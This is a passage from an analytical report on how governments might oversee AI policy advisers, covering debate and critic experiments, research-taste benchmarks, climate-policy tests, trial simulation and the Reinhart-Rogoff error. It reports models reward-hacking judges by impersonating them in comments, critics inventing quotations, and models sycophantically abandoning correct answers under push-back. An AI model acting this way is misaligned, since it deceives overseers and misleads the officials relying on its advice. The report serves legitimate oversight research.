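This comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a real adviser would usually argue for the answer it believed. The published breakdown implies that judges were right in 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser that chose its own side, consultancy would match debate when the adviser was right about 70 per cent of the time, and would give better results on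 average when the adviser was right more often than that. The case for adding an opponent is therefore strongest when the ministry doesn't know how often its adviser is right.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate outperformed consultancy by a smaller margin and did not consistently outperform having the judge answer alone.

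Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help. In their version, no model has to argue against its own assessment. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version leaves out the critic. The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

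| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

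In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also did much less checking once a critic joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of general ability.

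The gains came mainly from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference. The ministry could easily test a critic by showing it old recommendations with known results and checking whether it spots the bad ones more often than the ministry's own economists do. But it could not run this test on policies that nobody has tried, which is where it most needs the critic.

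### People and language models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no documents or answers that the judges lacked. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten little-known technologies, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. The five experiments included 507 people in all, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic.

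Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who judged a debate alone, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single consultant. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group started unusually low. The other four groups began between 50 and 52 per cent, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily arise by chance.

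Combining independent judgments looks more promising. When the researchers pooled people's answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and weighting votes by confidence raised it to 65.3. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent of all judges. A ministry could therefore have several officials judge a debate separately, and seek more evidence if the majority is hesitant.

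The debates affected the accuracy of language-model judges differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48. A judge already right 85 per cent of the time has little to gain from a debate in which one side always argues for a falsehood.

### Training models to argue

Those experiments used models as their developers had released them. Others trained models to argue or to explain themselves.

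Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used an adversarial game to train models to write solutions that a small verifier could check. As Elasky and colleagues note, this method is meant to make the reasoning legible, not the conclusion true. A legible case for the wage subsidy would help the ministry find the deadweight estimate it depends on, but the ministry could not tell from the case whether that estimate is right.

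Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind. It worked as follows:

1. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family writes a solution to a hard maths problem.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
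4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remainder.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In a version without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One of its tricks was to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

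With the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without it, and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. The 2-point gain is small, but the stability is more important for uses such as policy advice, because a developer without an answer key can't see accuracy falling and can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle flaw. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think models trained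 by debate will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict them. They describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

In a further test, the team rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. So an honest opponent who knows that public works would beat the subsidy might still lose the debate.

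Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to counter obfuscated arguments. One small Llama model, the prover, broke down a claim about a long passage into parts. Another, the estimator, estimated the probability that each part was true, and a stronger model checked the final part. Training hardly changed the prover, which often produced parts that had little to do with the original claim. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50 per cent.

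Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. The experiment can't establish that, because the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and could barely play the game. It also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test the protocol's main purpose. It does show that a weak model may learn nothing from a reward that favours honesty in equilibrium.

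### How far persuasion moves judges towards wrong answers

The COVID-19 experiment shows that one persuasive adviser can mislead many judges. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who was initially right. Only 49.3 per cent of these judges were still right at the end, and among those with mainstream views the figure was 39.5 per cent. Consultants arguing for the right answer did somewhat better, and persuaded 74.7 per cent of the judges who had started out wrong. That advantage was small considering that the consultant was a 2024 model.

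Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often when an opponent argued the other side, in 8.6 per cent of debates compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Debate also made their confidence a better guide to accuracy, although Rahman and colleagues found that judges remained overconfident under both methods.

A more skilled deceiver may not do much better in a debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the general ability of the deceiver and of the overseer. In its debate game, the deceiver's performance did not improve with its ability, but the judge's performance improved with the judge's own ability. The paper's explanation is that the deceiver's opponent also becomes more skilled. This protection depends on the two sides opposing each other.

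Two copies of one model may not argue equally well on every question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on questions with no objectively right answer, models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. If both copies believe the wage subsidy is best, the one told to argue for training will tend to be less persuasive, and the ministry could mistake this for weakness in the case for training.

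Copies of one model make poor juries for a similar reason. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven language models discuss a debate before deciding. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

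*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes relying less on persuasion. Two models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check. This would suit the dispute over deadweight, unless both models make the same mistake and so never raise it.

### Which results resemble policy advice

The researchers knew the right answer to every task in the table. The experiments differ in what the judge could see and in how well debate did compared with a single adviser.

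| Experiment | Task | Did the debaters hold information the judge lacked? | Did debate beat a single adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about a hidden passage | Yes | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | COVID-19 claims | Yes, reference sources | Yes, by 10 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Maths, code, logic, images | No | By a smaller margin |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and logic | No | In three of five pairs |
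| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Little-known technologies | No, only broader knowledge | Unclear |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | The same | No, only broader knowledge | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, training | Maths | No | Yes, by 2 points |

Policy advice partly resembles the experiments with hidden information. The ministry's adviser has read millions of employment records that ministers haven't, and an opponent with the same access can point out gaps in them. Ministers also have prior opinions, like the judges of the COVID-19 claims. But when debaters disagree about an untried policy such as public works, they have no such records to reveal.

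None of these experiments had judges choose between policies and then compared their choices with later trial results. The closest evidence on choosing without an answer key comes from research proposals.

### Choosing between proposals before anyone knows the result

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The answer key is the opinion of experienced researchers, who scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only confident judgments, and only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

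The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so these scores can't reliably rank the models. But they give little reason to think the models' skill at maths and coding carries over to this kind of judgement.

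Both the researchers and the models may have had too little chance to think. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the best model wrote little and apparently could not search the web. The human figure also depends on discussion and heavy filtering, before which the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. A ministry that used expert opinion to check an AI's policy ranking would face the same difficulty, because experts might agree on close questions hardly more often than by chance.

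Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, could check AI models' rankings of proposed experiments against the results. Six leading models read seven papers on language processing, proposed follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would succeed and ranked them. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors assessed the results. Kanke could therefore see how the low-ranked experiments turned out, whereas a government never sees the outcomes of options its adviser advised against.

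The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick. But Kanke could not show that these choices did better than the experiment each model had written down first. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the plans. An adviser may therefore suggest many worthwhile policies but add little by ranking them.

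### Hanson's proposal for policy debates

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, suggests using a language model to judge policy debates. He argues that conventional wisdom about policy often conflicts with details experts know, but that experts who point this out face accusations of political bias. Language models usually repeat the conventional wisdom when asked about a policy, although they have learned most of the conflicting details. A debater could point the model to those details.

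Two debaters would agree on a policy claim and a model to judge it. All three would begin by writing a position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater would then submit an analysis of up to about 2,000 words citing expert sources, and the model would reply with its own analysis and a revised position. After three rounds, the model's position would become the verdict. The participants could also agree in advance on a framework, such as economic efficiency, to avoid arguing about values.

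One reader objected that language models are too easy to manipulate, so the contest would become "a game of magic phrases". The DeepMind results support this worry, since critics there won votes by writing at length and inventing quotations. Hanson's word limits would help with length, and a program could check quotations against their sources. His common deadlines should also reduce the advantage of speaking second, which Carro and colleagues say earlier work found.

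Another reader disputed that people would accept a language model as neutral. All sides already accuse these models of bias, and nobody can trace a model's reasoning well enough to refute the accusation. The bias could come from the internet text used in training or from the developer's filters. Having both debaters choose the judge would not remove a bias that neither knew about. The ministry could at least submit the same debate to several models and see whether the verdict changes.

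Hanson expects that three rounds will be enough to make the model notice conflicts between its first position and expert knowledge. Carro and colleagues' results are discouraging. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was correct on 13 per cent of specific points before the debates and 8 per cent after. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, but only from 4 to 20 per cent. However, a belief that comes from an instruction may be harder to change than ordinary conventional wisdom, and the debates were much shorter than Hanson's would be.

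### An experiment with real policies

Randomised trials could provide the missing answer key. The trials would have to be unpublished when the debates took place, because a language model may have read the results of older ones. The experiment could run like this:

1. Collect trials that compare several policies and will report within a year or two. For each, assemble the evidence that was available before the trial began.
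2. Have an AI adviser read this evidence and claim that one of the policies will do best.
3. Assign officials at random to read the evidence alone, to question the adviser, or to watch it debate an opponent that names a rival policy from the same trial.
4. Ask each official to choose a policy and give a probability that it will do best.
5. When the trials report, compare the officials' accuracy and the regret of the policies they chose.

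Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent would take about 350 independent judgments in each group. Judgments of the same trial are scored against the same result, so they aren't independent, and the researchers would need many different trials as well as many officials. Large trials would be best, because in a small one the worse policy may come out ahead by chance. If a trial's results are too close to show which policy is better, the researchers should give credit to officials who said they were unsure.

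The analysis should also report separately on the cases where the adviser was wrong. An opponent that kept officials from following half of the wrong advice would be valuable even if it sometimes talked them out of good advice, but the ministry would need to know how often each happened to decide whether to use one. The results would still cover only policies that someone had thought worth testing and could assign by lottery.

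## How AI policy advice scored where an answer was available

Governments could come to depend on AI advice long before anyone runs such an experiment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017. He said that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*).

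### Who should write the analysis

Furman had just launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis. He built it in his spare time with help from some research assistants and Anthropic's Claude, and used OpenAI's Codex for cross-checks. Irwin writes that such work used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Furman called the output "completely reliable" when fact-checking agents review it, though less creative than the best human work.

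The remark drew a lot of criticism, and Furman (2026) explained what he had meant in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. The council had about 35 people when he ran it, and he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He was once a junior staffer there, tracking data and drafting memos and reports, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 per cent of that job. It could not do the chair's job, which is mostly meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He also expects the remaining staff to talk often with outside economists who would challenge their ideas.

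*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects the replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said its work is "highly bespoke" because busy officials want to know how each new figure fits the president's agenda. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, noted that Furman's junior staff went on to run important institutions, and asked in effect where their successors would come from. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, had built AI tools at two federal offices. The tools made research faster, demand for it rose, and the offices needed more economists.

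This argument is mostly about who should produce the analysis. An adviser can produce excellent analysis and still not know which policy is best. A fact-checking agent can confirm that the unemployment rate in a memo matches the official figure, but it can't look up how many jobs a rejected policy would have created. Furman says that "any idiot" could now write 300 factually correct papers a year. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, AI analysts with opposing beliefs drew opposing conclusions from the same data, and reviewers found little wrong with most of their reports. A minister could therefore commission respectable papers both for and against the wage subsidy.

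Sahm's point also matters for oversight. Economists learn to recognise a doubtful deadweight estimate by making their own as juniors. If the ministry stops hiring juniors, it may have nobody in 20 years who can question its AI adviser.

### Combined climate policies

UNESCO and University College London tested what AI models know about the effects of climate policies, and presented the results at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the test covered up to 33 models and used nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy. The answer key for the policy questions came from En-ROADS, a simulator in which users choose policies such as a carbon price and see how much global warming it projects.

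The models were 90 per cent accurate on neutral questions about climate science, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). They also did fairly well on the effects of individual policies. On combinations of policies, however, EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports an accuracy of 33.8 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. That score covers the whole group, so an individual model may have done much better.

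Combinations are harder because policies interact. Suppose a carbon price alone would prevent 0.4 degrees of warming and wind and solar subsidies alone would prevent 0.2. Together they may prevent less than 0.6, because the carbon price would already have closed some of the coal plants that the subsidies would have displaced. Other policies strengthen each other. For example, electric cars reduce emissions more when the electricity is cleaner. A model can learn each policy's separate effect from what people have written about it, but it has to work out how the policies interact.

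Most alternatives to any recommendation are combinations of policies. If a government can adopt or reject each of 12 programmes, it has 4,095 possible packages, and only 12 of them contain a single programme. The ministry's adviser might correctly estimate the separate effects of subsidies and training and still misjudge a package of both. The package would achieve more than the sum of its parts if training prepared people for subsidised jobs, and less if both programmes helped the same people.

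The score measures agreement with En-ROADS, which is itself a simulator. Its projections depend partly on well-tested physics and partly on much less certain assumptions about how people and companies respond to prices, so an AI that disagreed with it could be right. That is unlikely to explain these results, though, because an adviser with a better understanding of climate policy would still agree with a reasonable simulator on most questions and score well above chance.

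The result is also weak evidence about an adviser that can run the simulator itself. Such an adviser could answer these questions by entering the policies, much as the language model in the study by Mi and colleagues tried out taxes in a simulated economy. Officials could oversee this adviser more easily because they could enter the same policies and check whether they got the same answer, though they would still have to decide whether to trust the simulator.

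### When the user disagrees

The same study tested whether 15 models would stick to correct answers when users repeatedly disputed them. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. EconoTimes reports that when a model abandoned a correct answer, it did so after a single objection in about four out of five cases. UNESCO links this to training that rewards models for agreeing with users.

This result suggests that arguing with an adviser is a poor way to test its advice. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100 and an official disputes every answer. The adviser gives up 33 of its right answers and, on the assumption most favourable to the test, all ten of its wrong ones. It was therefore right at first in 33 of the 43 cases where it backed down, or 77 per cent, so an official who took backing down as a sign of bad advice would usually be mistaken.

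The opposite danger is that the adviser repeats ministers' own opinions back to them. A minister who prefers training can object to the subsidy until the adviser changes its recommendation, and then announce that the AI supports training. The ministry can check for this without knowing which policy is best by giving the same evidence to several fresh copies of the adviser, telling some that ministers favour the subsidy and others that ministers favour training, and comparing the recommendations. Recommendations that follow the ministers' preferences contain little information about the policies, but an adviser that passes this check may still be consistently wrong.

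Accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. In a comparison of five models, it averaged 88.6 per cent in English and 78.3 per cent in Swahili. If the questions were the same, the models must on average have answered at least one in ten correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. A ministry that works in Swahili would get worse advice from the same system, but it could ask in both languages and look into any differences.

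### Confidence on easy and hard questions

An adviser's tone doesn't show which answers to trust. In allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026), the report's lead author, Leona Verdadero, says that models often "sound really authoritative" even when they are wrong. A stated probability is more useful because the ministry can check its calibration.

That check can mislead if most of the questions are easy. Suppose an adviser says it is 90 per cent sure of every answer, but it is right on 90 per cent of factual questions and only 34 per cent of questions about combined policies, roughly as in the climate study. If 95 per cent of the test consists of factual questions, the adviser is right about 87 per cent of the time overall, and its confidence looks only 3 points too high. On the combined policies, which are the questions that matter for choosing a policy, its confidence is 56 points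 too high.

The ministry should therefore compare the adviser's confidence with its accuracy separately on questions that resemble the ministry's decision. It can do this for combinations of policies in a simulator, or for trials with known results. It can't do this for policies that nobody has tried, because it can't calculate the adviser's accuracy on them.

### Predicting what a trial found

A trial provides a better answer key than a simulator because its outcomes come from real people. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines how much an overseer can conclude when a language model reproduces a trial's result. It uses two experiments in which participants were told how many of their fellow citizens cared about climate change.

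| | Andre and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,003 people in the United States | 3,361 people in 11 countries who believed in climate change |
| What the treatment told them | 79 per cent of Americans think people in the US should try to fight global warming | The level of consensus in their own country |
| Main outcome | Intention to express their views publicly | Intention to discuss climate change |

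The simulation works as follows:

1. Take what a participant answered before the treatment, and use it to describe a persona.
2. Have a language model answer as that persona after seeing the treatment, and in a separate session without seeing it.
3. Repeat both sessions and average the answers.
4. Compare the simulated effects with those in the human experiment.

Each simulated person therefore has an outcome both with and without the treatment, which no real person can have. This avoids Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference only for simulated people, so the ministry still has to find out whether real people would respond the same way.

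Matching the average effect isn't enough for that, because if the treatment works by correcting a mistaken belief, it should have more effect on people who were further from the truth. The study measures each person's misperception as their estimate minus the true figure, divided by the standard deviation of estimates in the human control group. If that standard deviation were 20 points, someone who thought 49 per cent of Americans wanted to fight global warming, when the true figure was 79, would have a misperception of −1.5.

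The study then compares gradients, meaning how much the outcome changes with each unit of misperception. A language model that made every persona more willing to speak up by the same small amount could match the average effect and still have a gradient of zero. Its results would not help a government decide whom to target with an information campaign. Similarly, in the analyses of American job training, methods that came close to the average effect were far off about which men benefited.

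Contamination is another reason to doubt a match, because a language model may have memorised a published result instead of predicting it. Claude Sonnet recognised the experiment by Andre and colleagues in 20 out of 20 attempts. This doesn't prove that it memorised the size of the effect, but a correct forecast for an experiment the model recognises is weak evidence that it would predict a new one well. An article might also influence a model that can't identify it when asked. The researchers included a separate model, OLMo, to investigate such exposure. The simplest protection is to record the forecast before the trial's results are published.

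Even an uncontaminated match on these experiments would be modest evidence that a model can advise on economic policy. Both outcomes are intentions stated in a survey, and writing plausible survey answers is close to what language models already do. By contrast, whether a jobseeker finds work depends on employers, competitors and the state of the economy. In *HouseholdBench*, where the questions were about money, leading models greatly exaggerated how much people would spend from a permanent rise in income.

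### A high correlation and a wrong choice

Researchers often summarise sets of forecasts with a correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts rise in a straight line with the true results and 0 when there is no such relationship. A high correlation doesn't mean that the forecaster can choose the best policy. For example, an AI could score a high correlation by correctly forecasting that three wage subsidies would raise employment much more than three reminder letters, yet still be wrong about which subsidy would raise it most.

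| Policy | True gain (percentage points) | Forecast gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 1 | 3 |
| Letter B | 2 | 2 |
| Letter C | 3 | 1 |
| Subsidy A | 11 | 13 |
| Subsidy B | 12 | 12 |
| Subsidy C | 13 | 11 |

The correlation is 0.95, but the AI ranks both the subsidies and the letters in reverse order, so it recommends Subsidy A, the worst of the three subsidies. Nearly all the correlation comes from predicting that subsidies do more than letters, which officials already knew. Their shortlist would probably contain only subsidies, and among those the correlation is −1.

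Choosing Subsidy A means 400 fewer of the 20,000 jobseekers get jobs, a difference of 2 percentage points. The claim that it beats all alternatives is therefore false, though a ministry that only wants a reasonably good policy might accept the difference.

Correlation also doesn't measure exaggeration. If an AI doubles its forecast for every untried policy, the correlation and the order of those policies stay the same. But suppose the ministry knows from a trial that training adds 4,000 jobs, and the AI forecasts 6,000 from the subsidy, which would really add 3,000. The ministry would choose the subsidy and add 1,000 fewer jobs than it would have with training.

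A test of AI advice should therefore report how often the AI puts similar policies in the right order, how large its errors are, and how far its first choice falls short of the best policy. Kanke's study of research experiments came close to doing this, because it included results for the experiments the models had ranked last.

### A ranking of policies for an economy transformed by AI

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a recommendation of the kind the ministry received. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The paper uses an automated method with several AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. The scenarios range from mild disruption of the labour market to a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human work. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy that governments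 would introduce in phases. Its main policy is a negative income tax, supplemented by industrial policy aimed at particular sectors.

Under a negative income tax, people whose income is below a threshold receive a share of the difference. If the threshold is 20,000 euros and the share is half, a person with no income receives 10,000 euros, and a person who earns 10,000 receives 5,000.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates 11 policies under several headings, including welfare, democratic empowerment, feasibility and durability across scenarios. Its stated aims are to protect consumers' welfare and spread the gains from technology. Any ranking of the policies depends on the objective, the alternatives considered and the predicted outcomes. Picking a single winner also requires deciding how much each criterion counts. For example,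 if a generous income guarantee scores 9 for welfare and 3 for feasibility, and a small tax credit scores 6 and 7, the guarantee wins only when welfare gets more than about 57 per cent of the weight.

A different policy can come first when the objective changes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that automate too much because each one ignores the harm to others when workers lose income and buy less. The objective is to bring automation back to the level that maximises the companies' combined profits, and in the model only a tax on automation fully achieves this. Retraining and giving workers a stake in their companies help partially, while a universal basic income and a tax on capital income do not reduce the excess automation.

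A negative income tax is not on that list, but like a basic income, it gives people money without changing what a company gains by automating. DeepMind's recommendation could still be right, because a basic income can protect people who lose their jobs even if companies go on automating too much, and that protection is closer to DeepMind's aim. *The AI Layoff Trap* also leaves out practical matters such as political feasibility, which Jacobs and Imas include.

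If "least regret" means minimax regret, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the other policies ranks first. The invented scores below show how.

| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if disruption is severe | Largest regret without citizens' shares | Largest regret with citizens' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Negative income tax | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
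| Shares in AI companies for every citizen | 1 | 10 | – | 8 |

When the list contains only retraining and a negative income tax, retraining has the smaller worst-case regret. Adding citizens' shares makes retraining's regret under severe disruption much larger, because citizens' shares do far better than retraining in that scenario. The negative income tax then has the smallest worst-case regret, even though no scores have changed and citizens' shares rank last. An overseer should therefore ask how the 24 policies were chosen and whether the recommendation changes when some are removed.

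The recommended strategy also combines policies, phasing in a negative income tax and industrial policy. The 24 policies can form more than 16 million packages, even ignoring timing. Scoring each policy separately would not show which package is best, and AI models did very badly on combinations in the climate study. A method that gives several agents time to work through each package might do better, but it would have to be tested on packages whose effects are known.

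Predicted outcomes are the weakest part of the case. No country has had an economy that hardly needs human work, so there are no records or trials of any policy in one. Ratings by AI agents can show what the agents expect, but adding more agents would not remove a mistake they all share.

The overseer can still test the method by repeating the ratings with different language models, as Regmi and colleagues did with their simulated town, to see whether the negative income tax stays on top. It could also add policies from finished trials whose results are not yet published, without telling the agents which ones they are. If the agents rank those policies wrongly, there is little reason to trust their ranking of the rest.

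Introducing the strategy in phases lets a government test some of it. The government could try the negative income tax in a few regions now and measure whether people work less, whether poverty falls and what it costs. Those results would help it decide how to respond to mild disruption, but they would be much less useful for an economy with few jobs, where people's willingness to work would hardly matter. Before it starts, the government should therefore write down which changes in employment or wages would trigger the next phase, and what evidence it would want by then.

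## Expert models that were confident and wrong

AI policy advice is too new for anyone to have traced many of its failures. Economists have given governments confident advice based on models for much longer, and critics have sometimes found exactly where a model went wrong. Three such cases are documented well enough to show what the error was, who found it and what information they needed to do so.

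### Public debt above 90 per cent of GDP

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Reinhart and Rogoff compared economic growth at different levels of public debt. They sorted each country's years into four groups by ratio of debt to GDP and averaged the growth rates. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, average growth was between 2.8 and 4.1 per cent in the three groups with lower debt and −0.1 per cent when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP.

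Reinhart and Rogoff were fairly careful about cause and effect, writing that high debt was "associated with" lower growth. Others repeated the finding with more certainty. NBER's summary for general readers, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), began by saying that growth typically slows when debt reaches 90 per cent. US Representative Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House passed, called the study "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above this level harms growth. George Osborne, then the UK's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, also cited the work often while European governments were cutting spending.

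Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, recalculated the average for years above 90 per cent and got 2.2 per cent instead of −0.1. They traced the difference to four things:

- A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. It therefore skipped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The calculation omitted some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, all of them years of very high debt.
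- Every country counted equally, however many years it had spent above 90 per cent.
- New Zealand's figure of −7.6 became −7.9 when Reinhart and Rogoff copied it to a summary sheet.

Herndon and colleagues also calculated what happens when only some of these are present.

| Present in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip | 1.9% |
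| Missing years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Slip and missing years | 1.7% |
| Slip and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| Slip, missing years and equal weights | 0.0% |
| All four | −0.1% |

The slip, the missing years and the equal weights each lower the average by 0.3 points on their own but by 2.2 points together, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the error. Most of the extra damage comes from New Zealand. Without the missing years, its only year with debt above 90 per cent of GDP is 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 per cent. Equal weighting gives that year as much influence as the UK's 19 years of high debt. Restoring only New Zealand's four missing years raises the published average from −0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

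Correcting the spreadsheet error, the most embarrassing of the mistakes, would by itself have raised the published figure only to about 0.3 per cent. Equal weighting is partly a matter of judgement. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 years in one country may not provide 19 times as much evidence as one year, because each year resembles the one before. They object more strongly that Reinhart and Rogoff neither explained their choice of weighting nor checked whether the result held under a different one. The result would also fail the robustness condition that debate and interactive proofs rely on, because it changes by almost 2 points depending on whether four years of New Zealand's history are included.

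The critique appeared in April 2013, more than three years after the original working paper. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their data on a public website, but without the exact series, years and methods used in the article. In the first version of their critique, Herndon and colleagues said the public data had given them results close to their final ones, but they couldn't tell why these differed from the published figures. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on 4 April, and the critique was online 11 days later.

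One error was visible in the published 2010 article, in a table for 1790 to 2009 that lists each country's growth at each level of debt. The 14 figures for debt above 90 per cent average 2.0, but the table gives the average as 1.7. That is the average without Australia, Belgium and Canada, which the same slip excluded here too. A referee could have found the discrepancy by averaging the figures, but could not have told from it how much the error mattered to the main result.

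Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error and accepted that growth does not fall sharply at any clear threshold. They defended their weighting and said that in public they had always relied on medians, which showed a gap of about 1 percentage point. But the same errors had affected the medians. After Reinhart and Rogoff corrected the errors in May 2013, median growth was 2.5 per cent above the threshold and 2.9 per cent in the group just below it, a gap of 0.4 percentage points.

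The two sides' findings are closer than their argument suggested. *Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012) found that growth was more than 1 percentage point lower during periods when debt stayed above 90 per cent for at least five years. In the corrected averages of Herndon and colleagues, growth is also 1 percentage point lower above the threshold than just below it. The correction removed the evidence for a sudden collapse but left evidence of somewhat slower growth. Neither set of averages shows that debt causes slow growth, since a recession also raises debt by reducing tax revenue.

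### Multipliers in the IMF's forecasts

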